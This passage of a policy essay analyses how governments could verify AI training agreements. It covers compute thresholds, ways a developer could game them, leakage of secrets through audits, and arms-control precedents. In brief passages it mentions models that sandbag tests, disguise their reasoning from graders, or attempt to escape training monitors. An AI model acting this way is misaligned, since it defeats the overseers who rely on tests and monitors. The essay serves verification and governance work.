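A facility just too small for satellites to find could thus pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days. The detection floor for a Prover with unregistered chips is therefore roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a three-month run and 10²⁶ for a year-long one. Smaller runs would probably go undetected unless someone talked or left a financial trail. Active concealment raises the floor, because Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Norland's warehouse, with 40,000 chips, falls in that range.

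The true floor could be higher or lower. The satellite result comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. But as algorithms improve, training runs below 10²⁶ FLOP can produce more capable models each year.

### When the work isn't clearly training

Training rules are written as if training were separate from inference. In reinforcement learning the two overlap, because a model produces its attempts at a task through inference. Norland could use its 9,000 customer-serving chips to produce attempts for a model in the warehouse, and a classifier would correctly classify their work as inference. Whether those attempts count towards the limit depends on how the rule counts compute.

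Rahman and Tajdari's ordinary training jobs had no category for reinforcement learning, and Gargiulo and Kulp recorded only fine-tuning. Several of the disguises in the two studies mixed weight updates with inference, which legitimate reinforcement learning also does. A regulator would therefore need to run new tests of these classifiers before using them on current frontier training. Rahman also considers reinforcement learning easier to spread over many sites than pre-training.

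Research experiments are smaller and harder to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how governments could enforce a ban on research that makes AI more capable. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ FLOP, for around half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. At the speed of Norland's run, eight H100s would finish such an experiment in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

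Even on a monitored chip, a classifier can't easily separate forbidden research from permitted work. It could help enforce a ban on all new training, but most realistic rules would ban only some experiments, and Scher doubts that a classifier could distinguish those from permitted ones using signals such as power draw. The Verifier has a second chance to detect a secret project when its researchers want to use their discovery. Some ideas work in small experiments but fail at scale, so the researchers may need a large, monitored cluster to test them, and inspectors could review the training code there for unfamiliar methods.

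AI systems that do research would remove more of these opportunities for detection. They can work through ideas and write code using inference alone, so the Verifier would have to examine the content of prompts and replies, which users can disguise. Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem and expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the best ways of finding them. For now, a covert project still needs some of the perhaps tens of thousands of people who can advance frontier AI, and any of them might report it. If AI systems take over their work, the project will still need chips but will no longer need these people.

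## From a verified record to a finding of compliance

An authentic record shows what the Prover did, but the Verifier still has to work out whether the rule allowed it. Suppose Norland's training transcript has passed every check and Norland has no undeclared runs. The wording of the rule then mostly determines how much of the remaining work a program can do.

### Counting the computation

The best-known compute rule is in the EU AI Act. According to the current legal text on the European Commission's page *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. A company may train a model above this threshold, but it must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the model's risks. The notice is due within two weeks of when the company knows that the model will cross the threshold, which may be before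 training starts. A Verifier would therefore need the company's plans as well as its transcript.

The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines that describe two ways to count. One starts from the model:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *C* is the total FLOP, *P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. If Norland's declared model has 200 billion weights and trained on 21 trillion tokens, *C* is about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The other method starts from the hardware:

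*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *L* the time in seconds, *H* a chip's peak speed and *U* the share of that speed it actually reached. With a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and a *U* of 40%, Norland's 90 days on 8,000 H100s again come to about 2.5 × 10²⁵.

The weakest input is *U*. If Norland claimed a *U* of 16%, the hardware method would give 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. The Verifier could show that this claim was false by counting the weights and tokens in the transcript. But the short formula works only for dense models. For a mixture-of-experts model such as Llama 4 Maverick, entering all the weights would overstate the total by a factor of about 24.

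The Commission accepts estimates that, in the company's best judgement, are within 30% of the true figure. A company could therefore honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run that used 1.04 × 10²⁵.

### Which operations count

Suppose Norland also trains a smaller model, with 100 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens. This run takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the short formula. The table shows how the guidelines apply to several variations on it.

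| Variation | Total (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 × 10²⁴ | No |
| The larger model writes 10 trillion tokens, and Norland trains on the best trillion and keeps them all private | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| The same, but Norland publishes everything the larger model wrote | 9 × 10²⁴ | No |
| The smaller model learns to imitate the larger one's predictions (distillation) | 9 × 10²⁴ or 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Unclear |
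| Norland averages the weights with those of another model that took 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Norland fine-tunes the model with another 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| An unrelated company does the same fine-tuning | 9 × 10²⁴ for Norland | No |

Companies have to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data they discard. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. Read literally, this exemption would let Norland fall below the threshold by publishing a synthetic dataset, without changing the model.

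For distillation, the guidelines exclude the computation used to train the larger model, here 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They don't state explicitly whether to count the larger model's predictions during distillation. Predictions for all 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to change the answer.

When the original developer fine-tunes its model, the computation used counts toward the model's total. Another company becomes responsible for the modified model only if it uses more than about a third of the original computation, which is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in this example. This threshold is a poor guide to what fine-tuning can do. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that fine-tuning has quickly changed a model's abilities with far less computation.

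In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts are a kind of private synthetic data, so the guidelines appear to count the computation used to generate them, even if it runs on chips that normally serve customers. But the guidelines exclude training a separate reward model, safety testing, failed experiments and repeating calculations to save memory. A counter on the chip would include all of this work, so the Verifier would need the transcript to calculate the legal total from the counter's reading.

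Even an exact total of training compute doesn't determine a model's status. A company whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model lacks the presumed capabilities, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that each case needs its own assessment.

### Searching data that the Verifier may not see

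Some rules might limit what goes into the training data, such as Shavit's example of code for exploiting security flaws. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest a rule that caps the share of the data a public classifier may flag. To show compliance, Norland would commit to its dataset and to the classifier, the Verifier would pick documents at random, and a program would classify them without showing them to the Verifier.

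A small sample is enough for this kind of rule. To estimate the share to within a margin ε, with a chance α of understating it by more than that, the Verifier needs

*n* = ln(1/α) / 2ε²

documents. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error. For a margin of 0.1 percentage points and 99% confidence, *n* is 2.3 million. If Norland's 21 trillion tokens form 21 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, that is about one document in 9,000. If the classifier flags 0.8% of the sample, the Verifier can be 99% confident that it would flag less than 0.9% of the whole dataset.

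A total ban is much harder to check. If the dataset contains 1,000 forbidden documents, the sample has only about a 10% chance of including one, so the program would have to search the whole dataset. A classifier with 100 million weights could do this with about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 0.02% of the computation used in the training run, but its error rate is a problem.

If the classifier caught 95% of forbidden documents and wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent ones, it would flag 950 forbidden documents and 21 million innocent ones. Reading them all at a minute each would take people 350,000 hours, and Norland would have to allow it. The number of flags wouldn't reveal the violation either. Even if the Verifier knew the error rate exactly, the number of false alarms would normally vary by about 4,600, enough to hide another 950 flags.

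A search for exact copies of known documents would produce almost no false alarms, but Norland could evade it by changing a few characters in each document.

If the classifier is public before training, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose, Norland can reword forbidden documents until they pass. If the Verifier keeps it secret, Norland can't tell whether it is really designed to find trade secrets. As a compromise, Norland could commit to its data before the Verifier reveals the classifier. Norland could then inspect the classifier but not adapt the data to it. This method would work best the first time, because Norland would know that classifier when it prepared its next dataset.

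The Verifier also can't measure the classifier's error rate on data it hasn't seen. It could mix in forbidden documents of its own to find out how many the classifier catches, but someone both sides trust would have to read some of Norland's data to measure false alarms.

The transcript doesn't contain the facts needed to check compliance with some data rules. EU law requires developers to have a policy for respecting copyright holders who opt out of having their work used. A transcript can show that Norland trained on an article, but not whether the publisher had opted out when Norland copied it.

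### Rules about methods and abilities

Shavit suggests that rules could also limit the share of training steps that use reinforcement learning. A program can easily count those steps if the rule defines them. Suppose Norland's run has 100,000 steps of pre-training and 5,000 of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then makes up 4.8% of the steps. But if each reinforcement learning step takes ten times as much computation as a pre-training step, because the model has to generate its attempts first, reinforcement learning makes up 33% of the computation. The run would then meet a 10% limit on steps but exceed a 10% limit on computation.

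Norland could also have the model make 100 attempts at each problem, then train it on the best ten as ordinary text. This has much the same purpose as reinforcement learning but might not meet a rule's definition of it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that a developer could prove that a run used no reinforcement learning, but their plan can't yet verify a run that does use it.

A capability rule might forbid any model that scores above 50% on a test of hacking skills. Once Norland has committed to the finished weights, a program can run the test and prove the score. The rule still has to specify the test conditions, including how many attempts the model gets at each task. A model with a 20% chance of solving each task in one attempt would solve 89% of them with ten independent attempts at each. Tools, time limits and further fine-tuning can also change the score.

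A score above the limit proves a violation, but a model that scores below it may still have the ability. The model may have detected the test and underperformed, or the testers may not have found the best way to use it. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies' policies call for tests that draw out a model's full capabilities. But *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on one such policy, quotes a warning that no small team can match what internet users will discover after release. A limit would therefore have to be lower than the dangerous level.

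The EU's legal test is even harder to automate. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so whether Norland's model has them depends on what its competitors have built.

### Safety measures during training

A rule may require a developer to take precautions while a model trains. The developer can use a safety case to show that these precautions are adequate. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends them to decisions about developing a model, including training it.

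On 29 September OpenAI proposed practices for reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November the company was using safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

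Some of OpenAI's practices are specific enough for a program to check. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a likely serious breach is a false alarm. The table separates what a program could check from what people would have to judge.

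| Practice | A program could check | People would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Storing records of the model's actions so that nobody can alter them | Whether the stored records are complete and unchanged | Whether they contain what an investigator needs |
| Hiding the model's reasoning from the software that grades it | What information the grading software received | Whether the model still learned to disguise its reasoning |
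| Responding to alerts within 30 minutes | The times of alerts and pauses | Whether an alert that staff dismissed was really false |
| Blocking a model that recognises tests too often | Whether the measured rate is above the limit | How to measure recognition, and where to set the limit |
| Training without live internet access | Network settings and recorded traffic | Whether a capable model could still escape |

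A safety case combines such facts into an argument. Norland might argue that training is safe because its monitor catches 95% of the model's attempts to break out. A program could confirm that the monitor caught 95 of 100 staged attempts and calculate that the true rate for such attempts is probably between 89% and 98%. The program couldn't establish that a real attempt would resemble the staged ones, or that missing one in 20 is acceptable.

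The White House's September accord leaves such questions to auditors. It sets no detailed technical standards for what they must test, according to The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

### Checkable rules and real risks

The rule types can be ranked by how little they leave for people to decide, starting with the most mechanical:

1. A limit on total FLOP, with a complete list of what counts.
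2. A required procedure that leaves a log, such as pausing a run within 30 minutes.
3. A limit on the share of reinforcement learning, once the rule defines the term and the unit.
4. A limit on the share of data that a named classifier flags.
5. A maximum score on a named test under fixed conditions.
6. A ban on particular content, because people have to review the flagged documents.
7. A ban on a dangerous ability, because no test can prove that it is absent.
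8. A requirement that training be acceptably safe.

Regulators have good reason to use rules near the top of this list, because a company can't show that it complied with a standard it hasn't seen, and an inspector with wide discretion can favour some companies over others. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, criticises the White House for keeping its framework for reviewing new models secret. De Mooy points out that American export controls have long used public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also argue that governments can constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

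The objection to measurable rules is that companies may satisfy them without reducing the risk. Norland's distilled model might do most of what the larger one can and still count as 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Ansari notes that the computation used for frontier training has doubled about every six months, and at that rate a threshold set at the frontier would be 1/64 of the frontier level three years later. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but it hadn't committed to doing so.

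Shavit suggests combining measures, for example by applying a benchmark limit only to models trained with more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on code. It would be harder to meet the wording of such a rule without meeting its purpose, though its thresholds would still need updating. Shavit also cautioned in 2023 that developers couldn't yet reliably predict a model's abilities from the scale of its training.

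The EU uses its FLOP count as a trigger and leaves the final decision to officials. This is a sensible compromise within one legal system, where companies can submit evidence and courts can settle what the law means. Rival states have no such court, and each would suspect the other of using discretion for political ends. A treaty between them would probably have to rely on the more mechanical rules, with thresholds low enough to account for distillation and better algorithms, and a fixed date for revising them.

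## How an audit can leak weights, data and methods

To apply any of these rules, a person or program has to read part of Norland's transcript. The Verifier may be a rival state that wants to use what it reads, and even if the Verifier is honest, someone may steal the information from it. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power.

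### What a developer stands to lose

Norland's secrets range in size from terabytes to a single bit. The table gives rough figures for its declared model, which has 200 billion weights and was trained on 21 trillion tokens.

| Secret | Use to a rival | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Running the model without paying to train it | 3.2 × 10¹² bits (400 GB) |
| Training data | Training a similar model without collecting and cleaning the data | 3.7 × 10¹⁴ bits (46 TB) |
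| Architecture | Copying the design in its own next model | 22 bits to pick one of three million plausible designs |
| Settings and training recipes | Getting better models from the same chips | 10 bits to pick one of 1,000 known options; about 1,000 bits for a new idea in 20 words |
| Customer data | Spying on customers or winning them away | 1 bit to confirm that a company is a customer; 48,000 bits for 1,000 words of its prompts |
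| Timing and size of projects | Planning a competing release | 9 bits for a start date within a year |

The smallest figures assume that the rival already has a list of possibilities and only needs to know which one is right.

A short description of a training method can be as valuable to a rival as a full set of model weights. Published estimates of the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B range from $60 million to $120 million, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, so stealing the weights would save a rival roughly that much. A method that cuts the computation for training by a fifth would save $20 million on a $100 million run, and the same amount again on the next run of that size.

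Limits on outgoing data protect a model's weights much better than its training methods. A limit of 1,000 bits a second makes stealing the weights far too slow, but a 20-word description of a method would still leak in about a second. An inspector could also remember the method.

### Inspectors and audit machines

Shavit suggests removing the chips' storage and sending them to a neutral site for inspection, so that inspectors never enter the data centre. Cankaya expects inspectors and guards to work on site, and suggests that the Prover insist on teams from diverse backgrounds whose members watch one another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes on-site staff with limited outside contact. This mainly delays leaks, because the staff eventually go home.

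Baker and colleagues include interviews with a developer's employees among their verification methods. To explain why a training run was legal, an engineer may have to reveal how it worked.

The machines in the trusted cluster are a more direct route, since some of them belong to the Verifier and work on Norland's data. A machine can leak information by returning wrong results, and each fault can carry more than one bit because the choice of which check to spoil also carries information. Suppose the Verifier's machine reads that Norland trains on 2,048 texts at a time. It could return a different result from the other machines on the day's 2,048th check and no other. With 3,200 checks a day, a single fault can carry almost 12 bits. If the two sides tolerated ten faults a day, the choice of which ten checks to spoil could carry about 95 bits.

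The cluster could instead release only the number of faults each day. A number from 0 to 10 carries at most 3.5 bits, but the Verifier would not know which records had failed until the two sides investigated.

The risk of a leak also depends on where the cluster is. If every data centre has its own, the secrets stay on site, but there are many sites to guard, and a failure at any one could expose the secrets held there. A few shared clusters would be easier to guard, but Norland would have to send its data to them.

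### Traffic and other metadata

Hashes hide the content of Norland's traffic but not its volume. If each hash covers 150 packets, 20,000 hashes a second mean three million packets a second. A Verifier who sees that rate double in a month knows that demand has doubled. If the rate falls by a third and stays there for 90 days, Norland may have moved chips from serving customers to training a new model.

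Re-timing the hashes, as in the gateway by Cankaya and colleagues, doesn't hide how many are sent in a day. To hide that, Norland could send hashes at a constant rate and fill quiet periods with hashes of dummy data. At 32 bytes each, 40,000 hashes a second would be only 1.3 megabytes a second, so this seems practical.

Training records reveal other details. In Shavit's scheme, the Prover may have to report how far the weights moved between checkpoints so the Verifier can decide which segments to check. Those distances could hint at how Norland changes its step size during a run. A zero-knowledge proof could confirm each distance without showing the weights, but the Verifier would still see the distance.

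In the plan by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the Prover publishes hashes at every step, which would also show how fast the run is going and when it stops for repairs. If Norland commits to a public limit on total FLOP before training, rivals learn the approximate size of its next model months early. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect outsiders to infer only two design details, the number of layers and the approximate scale, and reply that regulators already require developers to disclose both. This reply is reasonable for a domestic regulator, but Norland might tell its own government things it wouldn't tell a rival state.

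### Guessing the data behind a hash

In Shavit's design, the Prover gives the Verifier a list of hashes, one for each item of training data, in the order the model used them. The Verifier can't turn a hash back into text, but it can hash a text it already has and look for the result in the list.

A Verifier can sometimes recover data from its hash by guessing. The toy hash from earlier squares a number, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder, and it gave 43 for the second batch of data. A Verifier who suspects that this batch is a number between 20 and 30 can hash all eleven candidates and find that only 25 gives 43.

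Norland can prevent this by appending a random number before it hashes. If it writes a random 7 after the 25, it hashes 257 and gets 89, so the Verifier's guess of 25 no longer matches. A single random digit isn't enough, because the Verifier could try all ten. With 128 random bits, trying them all for one guess would take about ten trillion years at 10¹⁸ hashes a second. Norland later reveals the random number inside the trusted cluster, where the machines use it to check the hash.

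Without random numbers, a rival with a copy of the public web could hash every page and see which ones Norland had kept. That would expose much of Norland's method for selecting data, which may be worth more than the pages themselves. The rival would have to clean and format the pages exactly as Norland did, because changing one character changes the hash, but it could do so if Norland uses a public tool.

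Each item needs its own random number. If Norland used the same one throughout, revealing it for one item would let the Verifier test guesses about all the others. The random numbers also create a problem for the protocol by Choi and colleagues, which calculates a model's starting weights from the hashes of its data. Norland could keep changing the random numbers until it got starting weights that suited a false record, so the numbers would have to come from a key that both sides contribute to.

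A model's design may also be guessable. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the Prover publish a hash of its private training specification, which follows a standard format. A rival that had narrowed the design down to three million possibilities could hash them all almost instantly to look for a match. The specification also contains the run's random seeds, which would protect it if they were long and secret. If they totalled only 32 bits, a machine computing a trillion hashes a second could try every combination of design and seeds in under four hours.

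### What a yes or a no gives away

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. If the Verifier expects the answer *yes* with probability *p*, the average information is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

When *p* is 50%, this is one bit. When *p* is 99%, as it might be for a routine check, it is 0.08 bits, so 40 routine checks would leak about 3 bits in total.

A Verifier can learn much more by basing each question on the previous answers. Suppose it knows only that Norland's run used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP. It asks whether the total was below 10²⁵, then 3.2 × 10²⁵, then 1.8 × 10²⁵, and gets the answers no, yes and no. Each question looks like an ordinary check against a limit but halves the remaining range on a logarithmic scale. After nine questions, the Verifier knows the total to within 1%. If the two sides had fixed nine limits in advance, the answers would only have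 placed the total in one of ten intervals, revealing at most 3.3 bits of information instead of nine.

Another defence is to limit the number of questions. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, describes a system in which an AI model inside a TEE reads the Prover's files and answers the Verifier's questions. A simple filter blocks every answer except "true", "false", "unsure" and "error". With *K* questions and *A* possible answers, the total leak is at most

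*K* × log₂ *A* bits,

so 40 questions with four possible answers leak at most 80 bits in a session.

Rowstron argues that this limit makes reconstructing model weights or a 256-bit key infeasible. This is clearly true of the weights, because extracting Norland's would take 40 billion sessions. But a Verifier that could ask about two bits of a key at a time would have all 256 bits after four sessions, so the limit has to cover all sessions under the agreement. Even one session would be enough to identify Norland's architecture among the three million possibilities, with 58 bits left over.

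The 80 bits also exclude any information leaked by how long each answer takes. A dishonest Verifier might word its questions so that the AI model takes longer over some answers than others. If the delay could be any length up to 20 minutes, in steps of one second, each delay would carry another 10 bits. Rowstron suggests that the system could release every answer after the same delay, such as 20 minutes, but hasn't implemented this.

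The system could also add noise to its answers. If it flipped each true-or-false answer with a probability of 25%, one answer would reveal at most 0.19 bits, and 40 answers about 7.5 bits. But the noise would also make violations harder to detect. To be 99% sure of one fact, the Verifier would need a majority vote over 19 independently noisy answers, so its 40 questions would be enough to check only two facts.

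Noise works better on counts. Suppose a classifier flags 18,400 of the 2.3 million documents in a sample, or 0.8%. The program then adds or subtracts a random number that averages about 100. This changes the share by only about 0.004 percentage points, too little to matter much for a limit of 1%. But the Verifier can no longer tell whether one particular document is among those flagged, because its presence changes the odds of any reported count by at most 1%. This protection, called differential privacy, weakens with repetition. After 100 such counts the odds could change by a factor of 2.7, so the number of questions the Verifier can ask would still need a limit. The noise also has to be generated inside the trusted cluster, since a Verifier who knew the random number could subtract it.

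### Records kept for later checks

Most of the designs require Norland to keep checkpoints and logs it no longer needs, in case the Verifier asks for them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want the Prover to save the weights after every training step and keep the most recent copies. For a model with 405 billion weights, 100 copies take 81 terabytes. Keeping a copy from each of 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes, so the Prover would more likely store occasional checkpoints and everything needed to recreate the steps between them.

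A thief would gain more from a stored transcript than from the finished weights, because the transcript also shows how to train the next model. Network taps record customers' prompts and the model's replies as well. Cankaya and colleagues propose that the Prover store the decryption keys with its plaintext records if that traffic is encrypted inside the data centre. Norland couldn't safely delete a conversation at a customer's request, because it would fail a later challenge if it couldn't produce the data that was hashed.

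The risk of theft grows the longer records are kept. If thieves had a 1% chance each year of reaching the archive, they would have almost a 10% chance over ten years. Deleting records earlier would lower the risk, but the Verifier would lose the chance to recheck them with better software. A compromise might be to keep weights longer than customers' conversations, because weights lose their value as better models appear, while conversations may stay sensitive.

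Encrypting the disks makes them less useful to a thief, who then also needs the keys. Rowstron's system gives both sides a detailed log of each audit, encrypted so that only the Prover can read it. If the Prover's key leaked years later, the Verifier could read every log it had kept. Cankaya wants confidential data to stay in the Prover's facility even when it is encrypted.

### What each party could learn

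The table compares the methods by what each adds to the risks Norland already faces. For example, Norland's own chips could contain backdoors even without an audit.

| Method | Verifier | Hardware supplier | Outside thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw disclosure | The whole transcript | Anything that a backdoor in the Verifier's computers sends out | The whole transcript, from either side |
| Trusted cluster | The agreed result, and perhaps a few bits through faults | The data under audit, if a rigged machine could get it past the guards | The Prover's stored transcript |
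| TEE | The signed report | Possibly everything inside, because the supplier designs the protection | Everything inside, if the thief can break the protection |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The statement, and often the architecture | Nothing from the proof itself | Nothing from the proof, but possibly the Prover's stored records |
| Network tap | Hashes and the volume of traffic | The traffic, if a rigged tap could get it past the splitters | The Prover's archive of traffic |

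None of the methods protects the Prover against theft from its own storage. Of the methods other than raw disclosure, the trusted execution environment (TEE) requires the most trust in the supplier, which may be a company from the rival state.

### Evidence detailed enough to copy

Cankaya argues that coarse figures, such as a model's total FLOP or the share of computing spent on training, aren't enough to catch covert AI development. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass, because a Verifier could in principle check it against any rule. But the data behind such evidence would also help a rival repeat Norland's work. If an agreement limited only total FLOP, the Verifier could use narrower evidence, but would have less information if the rules changed or it suspected a false record.

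One answer to this conflict is for the Prover to keep the detailed evidence in plaintext and give the Verifier only hashes of it. This removes the greatest danger to the weights, which is that the Verifier receives a copy. However, Norland must still defend a large archive, and the data must enter the trusted cluster whenever the Verifier challenges a hash.

Norland then has to rely on the promise that only agreed results leave the cluster. A narrow output protects large secrets well but small ones poorly. Cankaya says there is practically no tolerance for leaks to the Verifier.

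The promise may also cover only what the Verifier sees. One version of Rowstron's system sends material from the Prover's files to an outside company's AI model, because the small models that fit inside the TEE don't reason as well. The Verifier sees only the answers, but the outside company, which might be a direct competitor of Norland, sees some of the files. Rowstron expects that newer chips will eventually allow the larger model to run inside a TEE too.

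Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to show the data, but existing systems still reveal some information. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) acknowledges that its proofs of test scores reveal a model's general architecture, such as whether it is a transformer, the usual design for language models. In *TeleSparse* (2025), the key for checking a proof reveals what share of the model's weights are zero. According to Cankaya, standard systems make the number of layers public because the equations depend on it, though a newer system for image networks reveals only the approximate scale.

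Even a perfect proof reveals whether its statement is true. Nine proofs that Norland's total was above or below a limit would give the Verifier the same nine bits as nine ordinary answers. The Verifier's questions therefore need the same limits when Norland answers with proofs. Norland would also still have to store the records it needs to produce them.

Ammann and Dalrymple point out in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* that a safety evaluation today can require a developer to hand its model to an outside auditor. They propose placing a sealed guarantee processor beside each AI chip. The processor, they argue, could confirm that a model had passed without revealing anything else. This would be a clear improvement on handing over the model. But their essay argues for funding the research and contains no measurements, and Norland would have to trust the processor's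 maker with its secrets.

### Measured leakage

Almost all of this is analysis, and there are few measurements of what a working audit system leaks. The trusted cluster that Cankaya describes doesn't exist yet. Rowstron built a prototype and tested it on the code behind 21 published papers, where it reportedly could tell the right code from the wrong code, but the 80-bit limit is a calculation. The leaks in *TeleSparse* and in Solberg's Sable follow from how the proofs work.

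Researchers could test for leaks directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could hide a random 64-bit number among a model's training settings and have a team play the dishonest Verifier for a month, within the agreed limits on questions and faults. They would then measure the leak by counting how many of the 64 bits the team recovered.

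## How inspection regimes and disclosure laws have handled secrets

Governments have long had to decide how much an inspector may see. Arms-control treaties, disclosure laws and the first agreements with outside AI evaluators provide some evidence on whether fear of leaks prevents verification or only limits it.

### Earthquakes, chemical plants and warheads

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. They couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake using instruments alone, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, according to an article on AI verification in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy magazine. Each visit would have given some assurance about testing but also a chance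 to spy. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year didn't cover underground tests, of which they went on to carry out more than a thousand.

If, to take an invented example, 100 tremors a year had looked suspicious and ten of them had been tests, three random inspections would have caught at least one test 27% of the time, and seven would have done so 53% of the time. Neither three nor seven follows from seismology alone, and War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. Fear of spying clearly weakened this agreement, but the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty.

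The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows far more intrusive visits. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. In return, the convention lets the host protect its secrets through "managed access". The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain listed chemicals or their breakdown products, and it may ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings to enter instead of visiting them all. If it hides something, it must make a reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way.

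Inspectors have also made thousands of routine visits to declared chemical plants. Their equipment can compare a sample with a library of relevant substances and show only the matches, which keeps a company's other compounds secret. Companies have tolerated these visits for decades, so the protections seem adequate for ordinary commercial secrets.

No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so no one knows whether managed access would expose a state that was hiding weapons. The United States also weakened the rules on its own territory. Its implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and the Senate insisted that samples stay in the country for analysis.

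Nuclear warheads are the hardest of the three cases, since an accurate measurement of a warhead can reveal its design. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on an "information barrier", which takes the measurement but shows inspectors only a red or green light. Suppose a detector finds 4 kg of plutonium in a container, with 0.06 atoms of plutonium-240 for each atom of plutonium-239. If the agreed limits are a mass of at least 0.5 kg and a ratio below 0.1, the light turns green. It would also turn green for 3 kg with a ratio of 0.05, so the inspectors don't learn the exact mass or ratio.

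Prototypes worked in demonstrations, but the three parties never put the system into routine use. A green light shows only that the container holds plutonium of the right kind and amount, not that it holds a warhead. Each side also has to trust the electronics behind the light. Taking apart a randomly chosen copy could help, as it could with AI chips. Treaties that limited deployed warheads relied on simpler checks. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shape.

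### A signature that software lacks

Plutonium gives off neutrons and gamma rays that its owner can't switch off, but Norland's weights emit no such signal. A file containing a forbidden model looks much like a file containing a permitted one until someone runs it or compares it with a record. The trusted cluster does the same job as an information barrier, but it has to work on data that the Prover supplies, so the Verifier first needs proof that the data is genuine.

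A leak would also do more harm, because a rival with a copy of Norland's weights could run the model the same day. A rival that learned the exact mass of plutonium in a warhead would still have to build the warhead.

AI chips are physical objects that need power and cooling. War on the Rocks therefore places AI computing somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology, drawing on a comparison by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Silos are large, fixed and easy to tell apart from civilian buildings. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of inspections, partly because governments disagreed about commercial confidentiality, as well as biodefence and export controls.

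A data centre is as easy to see as a missile silo, but like a fermenter, it can have several uses. The same chips may serve customers, run research and support intelligence agencies. Vaynman and Andrew Coe argue that arms control is rare because the access that would reassure one state can also reveal the other's vulnerabilities. They argue that this problem is greatest where permitted and forbidden work share a building. An inspector who checks the size of Norland's run might also learn how quickly Norland's country can mobilise computing power and which sites do military work.

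A War on the Rocks article proposes a "filterability" requirement: inspection equipment should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to confirm what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The article says it is conjecture whether AI monitoring could meet this standard against another state.

### Publishing a summary of the training data

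The main dispute over secrecy in AI law so far concerns much less information than an inspector would need. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data that covers 12 topics, including the data's sources, approximate size and collection dates, and whether it contains personal or copyrighted material. Developers don't have to publish weights, architecture or the data itself.

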